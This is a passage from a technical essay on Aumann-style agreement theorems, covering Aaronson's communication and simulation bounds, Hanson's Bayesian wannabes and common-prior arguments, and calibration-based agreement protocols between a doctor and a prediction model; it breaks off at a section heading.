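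Aaronson's conjecture that reaching agreement in every state can require order n bits is a separate question. The proof of the upper bound can't settle it, because the proof tracks an average over the prior, and a very improbable state contributes almost nothing to that average, however much the parties disagree there.

A later protocol in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* needs only order log(1/ε) bits, but it assumes informational substitutes, meaning that each party's signal is worth less to someone who already has the other's. An appendix to the thesis shows that, under the same assumption, the parties can also compute a yes-or-no function, with probability 1 − δ, by exchanging order log(1/δ) bits. Neither result covers arbitrary evidence. Bedaywi and colleagues show that the bits exchanged can grow without limit when the parties announce which action they think best, even in games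 where a short conversation would be enough for a good decision. This result applies only to one protocol for choosing actions, so it doesn't raise the lower bound for estimates.

As of 5 December 2026, we know of no result that narrows either of Aaronson's two questions. This is weaker evidence that they remain open than it would have been a few years ago. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems. A month later, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that old problems in theoretical computer science were being solved too quickly for him to cover each one. That conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers and has no bearing on agreement.

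## The cost of simulating the other party's reasoning

At ε = δ = 0.1, 250 exact announcements are always enough for agreement, but computing even one of them could take longer than the parties have. In the nine-state example, Bob could check by hand what Alice would have said in each state. If Alice and Bob each hold 100 independent yes-or-no facts, however, there are 2^200 states. To interpret her first number, Bob has to consider each of the 2^100 sets of facts she might hold, average over everything she would then think possible, and check whether she would have announced that number. Her second number is harder to interpret because it also depends on what she inferred from his reply, and he has to reconstruct that inference for every set of facts. A computer that checked 10^18 states per second would take more than 10^24 times the age of the universe to go through all 2^200 states once.

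Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate an agreement protocol using an amount of computation that doesn't depend on how much evidence they hold, though it is still far beyond any physical computer. He nevertheless concluded that the fundamental reason people disagree is that the assumption of a common prior fails, rather than limits on communication or computation.

### Bayesian wannabes

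In his 1998 dissertation, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson studied *Bayesian wannabes*, people who would be Bayesians if they had enough computing power. A wannabe's estimate is the ideal Bayesian estimate plus an error, which can vary in any way from state to state.

Bayesian wannabes can disagree even when they have the same information. In one of Hanson's examples, two people estimate the value of a gold coin. They agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold by volume, but they use different approximations of π, so they arrive at different values even though each knows exactly what the other is doing.

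Hanson asked whether a lasting disagreement could come from a mixture of private information and computing errors, or whether it always involves a dispute about a computation, like the one about π. His answer uses the same averaging as Aumann's proof. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 0.1 higher than Bob's. Over the set of states consistent with that common knowledge, their ideal Bayesian estimates would have the same average, so her average error must be 0.1 higher than his. If each believes their own average error is zero, Alice thinks Bob's estimates are 0.1 too low on average, so they also disagree about Bob's average error.

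This second disagreement is about a fixed number, which anyone with enough computing power could work out without knowing the true state, so private evidence is irrelevant to it. Hanson proved a version in which the parties only nearly agree that they disagree, and only nearly trust their own averages. Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) concludes that disagreements do not fundamentally come from differing information about the world.

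The theorem describes parties who are already at an impasse. As Aaronson points out, it gives no protocol by which two wannabes who agree on all such fixed numbers could come to agree on the original question.

### A test for good faith

Parties with limited abilities can agree easily if they don't have to reason about their evidence. If Alice and Bob both ignore their evidence and say 1/3, they agree before exchanging any messages. But Bob could just as reasonably ignore his evidence and say 2/3, and then no conversation would lead them to agree. Aaronson therefore asks whether parties with limited abilities can agree after a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians would.

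He doesn't try to define the least effort that would count. Instead, he proposes a test that he considers certainly strict enough. A referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and the full transcript, and has to decide whether the speakers were Bayesians following the protocol or wannabes imitating them. The wannabes pass if, whatever rule the referee uses,

| Pr[referee answers "Bayesians" for real Bayesians] − Pr[referee answers "Bayesians" for wannabes] | ≤ ζ,

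where ζ can be as small as one likes, such as 0.00001. Aaronson compares this to Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

Alice knows less than the referee, so she can't tell from Bob's messages whether he is a true Bayesian, even if she has unlimited computing power. If she learned that Bob was a Bayesian wannabe and took his algorithm into account, her own messages would be statistically almost the same as before.

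These probabilities are averages over the common prior, as in the definition of (ε, δ)-agreement, so wannabes can pass the test even if they imitate Bayesians badly in states that are very unlikely under the prior.

### What the parties must already be able to do

Aaronson assumes that both parties have two abilities:

- They can calculate f, the quantity they are estimating, for any fully described state.
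- They can draw random samples from the beliefs either party would have before the conversation, whatever evidence that party holds.

He says it is hard to see how the parties could have formed opinions at all without these abilities. He doesn't assume that they can reason about each other's estimates after a series of messages, since that is what he wants to prove. His procedure uses the two abilities as ready-made subroutines, and he measures the computation it needs by how often it calls them. Approximate versions also work, as long as the parties can make the approximation errors small with a reasonable amount of computation.

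He suggests that the subroutines should be very fast, perhaps taking time logarithmic in n on many parallel processors. He thinks this models the brain better, because people forming an opinion go quickly to the relevant facts and don't review everything they know.

The sampling assumption is the one Aaronson considers debatable. Alice has to sample from Bob's beliefs as well as her own, and it isn't obvious how she could have access to his mind. Aaronson replies that Aumann's theorem already assumes she knows which states Bob would consider possible given any evidence. If she knows this as well as Bob does, Aaronson sees no particular reason why she couldn't sample those states as well as Bob can. He adds that people do something similar when they try to work out what someone else is thinking, by imagining a way the world might be and then what the other person would believe if it were that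 way.

This reply is more convincing about knowledge than about computation. Knowing which states belong to a set doesn't always make it easy to draw one at random, just as a person can recognise a correctly completed puzzle without being able to produce one. The procedure also requires more than Bob needs to form his own opinion. For that, he needs to sample only from the beliefs that his actual evidence supports, but the procedure requires both parties to do this for any evidence that either of them might have. If Bob is a radiologist and the other party is his patient, she would have to do this for any evidence a radiologist might have, which would be difficult for her.

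### Noise that hides small errors

A wannabe can estimate an average by sampling. If Alice draws 10,000 states that she considers possible and averages f over them, the result is typically within about 0.005 of her ideal estimate. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but not for the protocols described so far. If she has to announce her exact estimate, any error reveals to the referee that she is a wannabe.

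Choosing even a one-word message can take a huge number of samples. Suppose Alice should say "high" if her estimate is above 0.6 and "medium" otherwise, and her ideal estimate is 0.6000000001. She might need 25 billion billion samples to be reasonably sure of choosing the right word. Aaronson calls this situation a knife-edge, and there are examples in which the estimate is almost always on one.

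His solution is for everyone to add random noise to their messages, even parties with unlimited computing power. In the *smoothed standard protocol*, the speaker rounds her estimate to a fine grid and then shifts it by a random amount between −h and h, where h is between ε/50 and ε/40. The shift has a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, so small shifts are more likely than large ones.

If Alice's sampled estimate is slightly wrong, she now draws her message from a triangle that is slightly out of place. This triangle and the correct one overlap almost completely, so a single message gives the referee little evidence of which one she used. An error of size η gives the referee an advantage of at most about η/h, which is 1 per cent when h = 0.002 and η = 0.00002.

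The shape of the noise matters to the listener too. Bob judges how well each possible state explains the number he heard by estimating what Alice would have thought in that state, and his estimates are imperfect. With triangular noise, a small error in an estimate changes his judgement only slightly. If every shift up to h were equally likely, the same error could make him rule out a state that is possible. Aaronson notes that bell-shaped noise would also work but is harder to analyse.

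The noise adds few messages. By Theorem 11, the smoothed protocol brings true Bayesians to (ε, δ)-agreement within 2/(δε²) messages. The proof again uses Charlie, the observer who hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Each message is within 2h of the speaker's estimate, which confines that estimate to a range of width 4h, so Charlie's estimate is within 4h of the speaker's after every message. If Alice's and Bob's estimates differ by more than ε, Charlie's estimate must therefore move by more than ε − 8h, which is at least 4ε/5, between her message and Bob's reply. Moves this large raise the mean square of his estimates, and as in the earlier proofs, that can happen only a limited number of times.

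Wannabes who pass the referee's test also come to agree, because the messages are so close to the estimates. If the Bayesians they imitate reach (ε, δ)-agreement, the wannabes' own estimates are within 1.2ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ − ζ.

### The sampling tree

After the first message, Alice and Bob need averages that take the conversation into account, but they can sample only from the beliefs they had before it began. Aaronson's procedure therefore draws a very large number of samples in advance and then adjusts the weight of each one.

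Before the conversation, Bob draws K states he considers possible. For each of these, he draws K states Alice would consider possible if that state were the true one. For each of those, he draws K states he himself would consider possible, and so on. This produces a tree with K branches at each node and R levels, where R is the number of messages. Alice builds a similar tree from her own evidence.

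Suppose Alice now announces 0.60. For each of his K states, Bob estimates what she would have thought in that state by averaging f over the K samples below it. He then gives the state a weight of 1 − d/h, where d is the distance between that estimate and 0.60, or 0 if d is greater than h. His new estimate is the weighted average of f over his K states.

The table shows this for K = 3, with an unrealistically large h of 0.1 to keep the numbers simple.

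| Bob's sampled state | Value of f | Alice's estimate in that state | Weight after she says 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Before Alice spoke, Bob's estimate was the plain average of the three values, 0.67. It is now 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. State 3 no longer counts, because Alice wouldn't have said 0.60 if it were the true state. Bob can't draw new samples in light of her message, but the weights have the same effect.

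Later messages multiply the weights again. If Alice's second number gives states 1 and 2 new factors of 0.5 and 1, their weights become 0.4 and 0.5, and Bob's estimate falls to 0.44. To calculate those factors, he must know how Alice would have updated her estimate after his reply in each state. He works this out by weighting the samples one level down, which requires the samples below those. Each additional message uses one more level of the tree.

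### More than 2^36,864 calls

The tree contains K + K² + … + K^R samples. With K = 100 branches and R = 16 messages, this is about 10^32, and 100 branches are far too few.

One reason is that the noise is narrow, so most samples get a weight of zero. If the listener gave a message a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about a million samples to find one state that could have produced it. Such messages are rare, but the tree is so large that some branches will almost certainly contain hardly any useful samples, and the errors there carry over to the levels above.

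The hardest part of Aaronson's proof is showing that good branches outweigh bad ones before these errors reach the top. Each level can multiply the error from the level below by roughly (1/h)^(R/2), so over R levels the error can grow by (1/h)^(R²/2). Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so K has to be roughly (1/h)^(R²). The tree has about K^R samples, which makes its size exponential in R³. Since R is about 2/(δε²), the cost is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). The paper gives the number of steps as about

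exp[ 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²) ],

multiplied by the time needed to sample one state and calculate f for it. The number of bits each party holds, n, doesn't appear in this formula.

For ε = δ = 1/2, which is very loose agreement, Aaronson says this comes to more than 2^36,864 calls to the subroutines, but the formula gives about 2^41,900 when ζ is 0.00001. The last step of the proof also drops most of an earlier logarithmic factor, and restoring it raises the figure to about 2^107,000. With these corrections, the cost still does not depend on n.

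Aaronson offers two defences of such a large number. One is that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often useless in practice, taking n^40 steps for example, but is followed by much faster ones. He conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could be reduced to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). The other is that most of the computation comes from assuming that the parties can't take messages into account when they sample. Real people can probably take them into account to some extent, since they formed their opinions partly through earlier conversations.

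The second defence is stronger than the first. An algorithm that takes n^40 steps is at least polynomial, whereas this one's running time is exponential in the precision the parties want. Even if the exponent were 1/(δε²), the algorithm would take only 256 steps at ε = δ = 1/2, but 2^1,000 at ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson left open whether the running time could be made polynomial in 1/δ and 1/ε, and whether this could be proved impossible. He also asked whether a prior with a compact description, such as a network showing which facts depend on which, would make the task easier.

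In practice, the parties would do better to tell each other everything they know. This takes 2n bits, after which both know the state and can get the answer by computing f once. For the sampling tree to take less work at ε = δ = 1/2, each party would need more than 2^36,863 bits of evidence, and the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The theorem is important because it shows that the difficulty of imitating a Bayesian conversation doesn't have to grow with the parties' knowledge, though it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the imitation.

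### Minds that contain models of each other

A party who samples the other's beliefs has to represent a mind that is representing theirs. This raises a problem for the whole framework, because a complete state of the world has to include what Alice and Bob know about everything else, what they know about that knowledge, and so on without end. There would then be infinitely many states, but Aaronson assumes a finite number. He answers that brains store a finite number of bits, so most of these combinations can't occur. But then it is unclear how a brain could have room to reason about every state it might be in, a puzzle he relates to the self-reference arguments of Gödel and Turing.

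Aaronson thinks the sampling procedure makes this objection less serious but doesn't remove it. Alice no longer has to consider every possible state of Bob's brain, only the ones she samples. But at the sizes his proof requires, the samples are still far more than any brain could store.

He also expects the layers of knowledge about knowledge to run out quickly. Alice may have little idea what evidence shaped Bob's opinions about the world, but she probably has a good idea what shaped his opinions about her opinions about his opinions, if he has any, because there are few ways to learn such things. If so, the lower levels of the tree might need far fewer branches than the upper ones, but the paper's analysis uses the same K at every level.

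### Whether rational people must share a prior

Aaronson says that before this work he would have explained lasting disagreements by saying either that limits on communication and computation change everything, or that at least one of the parties is dishonest, irrational or indifferent to the truth. Afterward, he rejected both explanations and concluded that the common prior assumption is "fundamentally misguided". He wrote two versions of the paper, and the one for economists omits this argument and ends with the open problems.

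Aaronson doesn't think anyone believes that people literally share a prior. Five-year-olds at Sunday school are partly having their priors set for the first time, rather than using what the teacher tells them to update a shared distribution over possible religions. Aumann defended the assumption as a useful idealisation, but Aaronson gives two reasons to doubt that it is useful for understanding the causes of disagreement.

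One objection to the common prior assumption is about personal identity. The assumption requires an adult's opinions to follow from the prior she had as a baby and everything she has experienced since. Aaronson asks whether she is the same person she was at two months old and, if not, why the baby's prior should bind her.

Another problem is that nothing seems able to determine the common prior. A human's prior has to cover every possible experience, including those of a five-legged extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial's prior has to cover human experiences. Before either knows which of the two it will be, they have no reason to hold different priors, so the common prior can't depend on human genes. The same reasoning applies to beings in universes with other physical laws.

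Mathematics might offer a better way to assign probabilities to experiences. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed treating a sequence of experiences as less probable if the shortest computer program that produces it is longer. Aaronson objects that actual experience seems needlessly complicated by this standard. The arbitrary choice of programming language would also affect the probabilities of events that are about equally complex.

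Aaronson suggests that people's priors are part of what makes them who they are. Shakespeare's Julius Caesar decides, without weighing evidence, that he is in no particular danger on the Ides of March. If he had thought his death likely, he would no longer have been Caesar. Aaronson denies that this makes every prior rational and questions only whether exactly one is.

His argument works partly by elimination, and his theorems don't quite support it. They show that communication need not be a serious obstacle, but they don't establish this for computation, since the only imitation procedure he offers is physically impossible to run. They also don't address many other possible causes of disagreement he lists, including self-deception and mistrust.

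Hanson takes the opposite view of priors. In Aaronson's account, *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) traces differences between priors back to their causes. If a schoolteacher caused the difference, the two people had the same prior before they met the teacher, and the later difference is just one of experience. Tracing the causes further back leads to DNA, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

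Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this into a formal argument. In standard models everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can hold beliefs about how priors came about. Hanson adds a *pre-prior*, which describes what a person would believe before learning which priors nature had assigned to whom. He then requires people to be *pre-rational*: their prior must be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on that assignment. With q_A for Alice's pre-prior, and p_A and p_B for the two parties' priors, the condition for any event E is

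q_A(E, given that the priors are p_A and p_B) = p_A(E).

Suppose two astronomers, Alice and Bob, have the same data, but Alice's prior makes her 70 per cent confident that the universe is infinite, while Bob's makes him 30 per cent confident. If their priors had been swapped, Alice would have been 30 per cent confident, so by Hanson's condition her pre-prior must give an infinite universe a probability of 30 per cent conditional on the swap. She has to believe that the prior she received depended on the size of the universe, and that Bob's contained no information about it beyond what hers did. Bob has to believe the same with the roles reversed.

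Ordinary accounts of where priors come from don't support such beliefs. If genes make some people more optimistic than others, siblings inherit those genes at random, regardless of whether optimism is justified. Hanson says much the same about upbringing. If the astronomers accept that the process that produced their priors treated them alike and had nothing to do with cosmology, they can both be pre-rational only if their priors on the question are the same. The argument requires only that each astronomer's own beliefs be consistent, not that the two have the same pre-priors.

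Aaronson, who knew an earlier version of this argument, replied that understanding someone's perspective is very different from adopting it. Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without wanting to believe it. This explains how people can keep different priors, but it doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency, because Alice still has to say why the process that produced their priors should have been more reliable in her case than in Bob's.

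A better response is to question whether rationality requires the condition. Many sensible people think that if they had grown up among fanatics, they would hold fanatical beliefs and be wrong. By Hanson's definition, they are not pre-rational, because they think their priors could have been different while the facts stayed the same. The condition also doesn't tell them whether to revise their priors or their views about where those priors came from. Hanson's later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* reports that almost everyone who hears the argument seems persuaded, while *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls it "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

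Even if Hanson is right about what rationality requires, the sampling procedure needs a prior that both parties actually have and can sample from. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* needs no such prior and requires only that the parties' forecasts be calibrated.

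## Replacing the common prior with calibration

Aaronson showed that agreement takes few messages, but his only method for parties with limited computing power to work out those messages was far too slow to be practical. In March 2024, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* still listed computationally efficient agreement as an open question. Later that year, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth answered it in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* for parties who make many forecasts together and learn how each turned out. These parties need no common prior. If each is calibrated in a way that takes account of what the other has just said, they agree about as quickly as Aaronson's Bayesians.

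### One conversation a day

Suppose a doctor and a prediction model both estimate the risk that a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's training data cover far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They can't simply pool this evidence. The tutorial *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) points out that a doctor can't use the long list of numbers by which a model represents a patient, and may be unable to put an impression of the patient into words. A fixed rule for combining their initial estimates, such as averaging, isn't a safe substitute because no such rule helps in every situation.

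The doctor and the model therefore take turns giving estimates for one new patient each day. The model gives its estimates in odd rounds and the doctor in even rounds, and the conversation ends as soon as an estimate is within ε of the one before it. Both then learn whether the patient developed sepsis before the next patient arrives. The table, adapted from Roth's slides in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, shows four days with ε = 0.02.

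| Round | Speaker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Doctor | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Model | 0.34 | | 0.24 | |
| 4 | Doctor | 0.32 | | | |

The theorem assumes nothing about where the patients come from. The mix may change overnight, and an adversary who has read every earlier conversation may choose the next patient and the outcome. The patients need not be drawn from any probability distribution, so there may be nothing for a prior to describe.

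Nobody can check whether 10 per cent was the right risk for a single patient, because no two patients have exactly the same history and readings. Averages over groups of patients can be checked, so Collina and colleagues work out which averages matter for the purpose at hand and require forecasts to get those right.

### Calibration within a conversation

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.1 for half the patients and 0.7 for the other half, and these are the true rates in the two groups. The doctor predicts 0.4 for everyone, which is the true rate overall. Both are calibrated, but they could repeat these predictions to each other forever without agreeing.

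*Conversation calibration* rules this out by also taking into account the number that the party has just heard. Let p be one party's estimate in round k, q the other party's estimate in round k − 1, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The party is conversation calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

sum of (p − y) over all days with p = v and q = v′ is 0,

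counting only days on which the conversation reaches round k. In other words, on the days when the doctor hears 0.7 and answers 0.4, the outcomes must average 0.4. In the example they average 0.7, so the doctor fails.

This version is too strict to use. If the model's estimates have many decimal places, it may never give the same number twice. Each group then contains a single day, whose outcome is 0 or 1, so no estimate strictly between 0 and 1 could match it. The full definition therefore sorts the other party's estimates into *buckets*, ranges of equal width g. With g = 0.1, the doctor has to be calibrated over all the days on which the model's last estimate was between 0.7 and 0.8, and likewise for each of the other nine buckets.

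The definition also allows small errors, measured by *distance to calibration*, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 0.501 before every rainy day and 0.499 before every dry one, with equal numbers of each. It always rains after 0.501 and never after 0.499, so the error under a strict test is almost 0.5 per day. But changing each forecast by 0.001 would make them all 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.001 per day. A party meets the full condition if its distance to calibration over the N days in a bucket is at most f(N), where f should grow more slowly than N.

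### Much less than a Bayesian has to do

A Bayesian's estimate takes account of private evidence and the entire conversation, whereas conversation calibration concerns only the last two estimates. If each party's estimates are grouped into ten ranges, there are 100 combinations to check in each round, however long the conversation is. Checking every possible conversation up to round 10 would mean checking 10^10 combinations, which is more than the number of people on Earth, so most of those groups would never contain a patient.

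Calibrated parties also don't have to reconstruct each other's reasoning. The standard protocol requires this, which is why Aaronson's sampling trees were so large. A calibrated doctor can treat the model's 0.3 as a label and learn from past patients how often sepsis followed it, without knowing what data the model has or how it uses them.

A doctor could even meet the condition without looking at the patients, by learning how often sepsis follows each of the model's estimates and replying with that frequency. This doctor would fail Aaronson's test for good faith, because a Bayesian would use the evidence. Aaronson wanted such a test because parties could otherwise agree at once by ignoring their evidence and naming the same number, whatever the number was. Under conversation calibration, they can do this only if the number matches the average outcome.

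*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) applies the condition to conversations between AI systems and identifies it as what allows one language-model agent to rely on the probabilities another reports.

### The agreement theorem

Theorem 3.1 of *Tractable Agreement Protocols* covers any sequence of T days on which both parties are conversation calibrated. On at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days, they come within ε of each other after at most

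K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β)

rounds. The term β is the price of buckets and imperfect calibration. With subscripts h for the human and m for the model, it is

β = 3 [ g_h + g_m + f_h(g_h T)/(g_h T) + f_m(g_m T)/(g_m T) ].

The first two terms are the bucket widths. The other two are roughly each party's calibration error per day in a typical bucket. Narrower buckets reduce the first two terms but leave fewer days in each bucket, which makes calibration harder. With enough days, the parties can make all four terms as small as they like.

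Corollary 3.2 gives a simpler bound. If β is at most ε²δ/2, the parties agree within 2/(ε²δ) rounds on a fraction 1 − δ of days. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 2,000 rounds. For the same values, the theorem's limit falls to 1,000 rounds as β approaches zero, the same as Aaronson's. But the corollary requires β to be at most 0.0005 in this case. Even if both parties are perfectly calibrated within every bucket, the buckets can then be no wider than 1/12,000, and filling so many buckets takes a great many days.

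By the same theorem, conversations also improve accuracy. As long as at least a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each round lowers the mean squared error over all days by at least ε²δ − β. At ε = δ = 0.1 and with negligible β, if a tenth of the conversations last 102 rounds, the error falls at least 0.1 below that of the model's opening estimates. This is a large improvement, since always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25.

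### Why disagreement lowers the error

Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.3 on 300 days. The doctor answers 0.6 on 100 of them and 0.15 on the other 200. Because the doctor is conversation calibrated, 60 of the 100 patients given 0.6 develop sepsis, as do 30 of the 200 given 0.15.

| Doctor's answer | Days | Cases of sepsis | Model's mean squared error | Doctor's mean squared error | Reduction |
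|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |

In each row, the reduction is the square of the gap between the two estimates: 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.15² = 0.0225. This holds in general. If the outcomes in a group average v, then for any other estimate x,

mean((x − y)²) = (x − v)² + mean((v − y)²).

The cross term, 2(x − v)(v − y), averages to zero because v − y does. A calibrated reply therefore never raises the mean squared error, and lowers it more the further it is from the estimate it replaces.

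Let ε be 0.2. The 200 conversations in the second row end because 0.15 and 0.3 differ by less than ε, and the doctor's estimate is final for those patients. The other 100 conversations continue. In round 3 the parties swap roles, and the model's calibration ensures that its new estimates are at least as accurate as the doctor's.

Each day on which the latest two estimates are more than ε apart contributes more than ε² to the reduction in total squared error. If this happens on more than a fraction δ of days, the mean squared error falls by more than ε²δ in that round. This error can't start above 1 or go below 0, so there are fewer than 1/(ε²δ) such rounds after the opening estimate. Once those rounds are over, all but at most a fraction δ of the conversations have ended.

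Buckets and imperfect calibration slightly reduce the improvement at each step. Within a bucket, the model's estimates may be a little higher on the days when sepsis occurs, and grouping them hides that information. This reduces the improvement by at most g per day. Small calibration errors also have only a small effect, because a small change in a forecast changes its squared error only slightly. The term β covers both effects.

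This bound, like Aaronson's, can be divided by about four. A calibrated estimate of v has a mean squared error of at most v(1 − v), which is never more than 1/4. The doctor's first reply already brings the error down to at most 1/4, so about 250 rounds are enough when ε = δ = 0.1 and β is negligible.

The printed theorem slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. It counts k reductions by round k, measured from whichever party's opening estimates were better. This fails for k = 2, because the round-2 estimates are the doctor's opening estimates and can't be more accurate than themselves. The argument above gives k − 2 reductions from the model's opening estimates and k − 3 from the doctor's. The last lines of the printed proof also add β where they should subtract it. Neither error changes how the number of rounds depends on ε and δ.

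### The same proof with a different average

Aaronson's proof follows the mean square of the parties' estimates, which rises during the conversation. For calibrated estimates p, this is equivalent to following the error. Calibration makes the mean of p × y equal to the mean of p², so

mean((p − y)²) = mean(y²) − mean(p²).

The outcomes don't change during the conversation, so the error falls by exactly as much as the mean square of the estimates rises. Over the 300 days in the table, the mean square rises from 0.09 to 0.135 and the error falls from 0.21 to 0.165.

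Aaronson's proof averages over all the states that the prior allows, weighted by probabilities that both parties accept, while the calibration proof averages over days that have actually happened. A mistaken prior can therefore make Aaronson's guarantee worthless without either party noticing, but the parties can detect miscalibration from the records.

Hanson's result that nobody can publicly predict the direction of the next disagreement has a counterpart here too. Once both parties are calibrated to the same outcomes, this kind of prediction stops working. In the table, for example, the doctor's answers to 0.3 average 0.3. The exception is the model's opening estimate, which can come from any model, however poor. If sepsis occurs on half of the days when the model opens with 0.3, the doctor's replies will average 0.5, and anyone who has seen the records can predict that they will usually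 be higher than 0.3.

### Recovering the theorem for a single conversation

Aaronson's theorem is about one conversation between two Bayesians, while the new theorem is about conversations held over many days. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* derives a bound like Aaronson's from the new theorem in two steps.

The first step is to show that a Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation calibrated. Suppose each day's patient is drawn independently from a known distribution, which a Bayesian doctor uses as a prior. One day, the doctor estimates that the patient will develop sepsis with probability 0.6. Imagine redrawing this patient's outcome by a lottery in which sepsis has probability 0.6. Since 0.6 was already the correct probability given everything the doctor had seen, the lottery doesn't change how likely any combination of conversation and outcome is. So whatever holds with the lottery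 also holds without it.

With the lottery, the doctor always announces the true probability just before the draw. Over many days, the outcomes that follow an estimate of about 0.6 must therefore average about 0.6, just as a long series of coin tosses comes close to half heads. This holds whatever the model has output beforehand, even if the model isn't Bayesian. Over T days, the doctor's distance to calibration grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the error per day shrinks toward zero. The proof needs a measure as lenient as distance to calibration because a Bayesian may never give exactly the same estimate twice.

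The second step relies on the days being interchangeable. If both parties are Bayesians who know the distribution, they learn nothing useful from earlier patients. The length of each conversation then depends only on that day's patient, so a long conversation is equally likely on every day. Over a long enough sequence, Theorem 3.1 limits the fraction of long conversations to δ, so the probability that the first conversation is long is at most δ. That conversation would go the same way if no others followed, so the bound also holds for a single conversation.

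The resulting bound is 3/(ε²δ) rounds, three times Aaronson's. The factor of three comes from splitting the permitted failure probability δ equally among three risks: that the doctor is miscalibrated, that the model is miscalibrated, and that the conversation is long. The first two risks vanish as the imaginary sequence of days grows, so nearly all of δ could go to the third, which would reduce the factor to almost one.

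The two theorems also give slightly different guarantees. Aaronson's guarantees that after some number of messages, the same in every state, the estimates are close with probability 1 − δ. In the recovered version, each conversation stops when the estimates first come close, which is easier to achieve. The same argument gives Aaronson's version if the parties keep talking for a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping.

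Stopping at the first match also leaves the last message unanswered. On day 1 in the first table, the doctor's 0.32 ends the conversation because it is close to the model's 0.34. If the conversation had continued, the model's next estimate might have been 0.5.

### How general the result is

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* describes its theorems as strictly more general than the Bayesian ones. This is mathematically correct, since that kind of result follows from them. But for people who want to settle a disagreement, the two approaches suit different situations.

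The most obvious difference is that conversation calibration needs a series of cases with known outcomes. In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. They have only one such question, and by the time they know the answer they no longer need a forecast. Bayesians with a common prior could reach agreement by talking. For everyone else, the new theorem helps only if the question belongs to a long series on which the parties have already become calibrated.

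Even then, it guarantees nothing about a particular patient. The days without agreement could all involve the same rare illness, and accuracy could improve on average while getting worse for some patients. Take the 100 days on which the model gave 0.3 and the doctor answered 0.6. Suppose half the patients were children, of whom 30 per cent developed sepsis, and half were adults, of whom 90 per cent did. The doctor's answer lowered the mean squared error by 0.27 for the adults but raised it by 0.09 for the children, whose rate of sepsis matched the model's prediction. The doctor is still conversation calibrated, because the condition groups patients only by what the parties said about them.

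Both parties also have to meet the condition. A doctor might say 0.9 for every patient although only 40 per cent develop sepsis. With ε = 0.1, the two agree only when the model's estimate is at least 0.8. A calibrated model can give such estimates for at most half the patients, because at least 80 per cent of the patients who receive them must develop sepsis. Exchanging estimates with this doctor can even make the model's estimates worse. The model might start with accurate estimates of 0.1 and 0.7, receive 0.9 each time, and then reply 0.4 for every patient. Those replies are calibrated and much better than the doctor's, but they are less accurate than the model's first estimates.

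An algorithm can keep the model's side of the conversation calibrated no matter what the other party does. Whether doctors are calibrated in this sense is an empirical question. A Bayesian doctor with a correct prior would be calibrated, but one with a mistaken prior might not be. Aaronson's theorem would still apply to two Bayesians who share a mistaken prior, with probabilities taken from that prior, so they would still expect to agree. But the new theorem might not apply to their conversations about real patients, because they might not be calibrated.

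Finally, agreeing on an estimate no worse than either party's first one is a modest achievement. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the theorem does not address information aggregation, which means reaching the estimate the parties would hold if they pooled all their evidence. If the doctor and the model both predict 0.4 for every patient, and 40 per cent of patients develop sepsis, they meet the condition and agree at once, but neither has learned anything about who is at risk.

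## Turning a prediction model into a conversation partner

A trained prediction model turns a patient's data into a number, but it cannot respond when a doctor disagrees. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* presents an algorithm called Converse that lets any model respond, without retraining it. Converse keeps the model conversation calibrated whatever the doctor says and however the cases turn out. Each reply takes little more than a table lookup, whereas Aaronson's method needed an enormous tree of samples. However, the proof requires about 14 trillion days of data for agreement within 0.1 on 90 per cent of days.

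### A separate forecaster for every round and bucket

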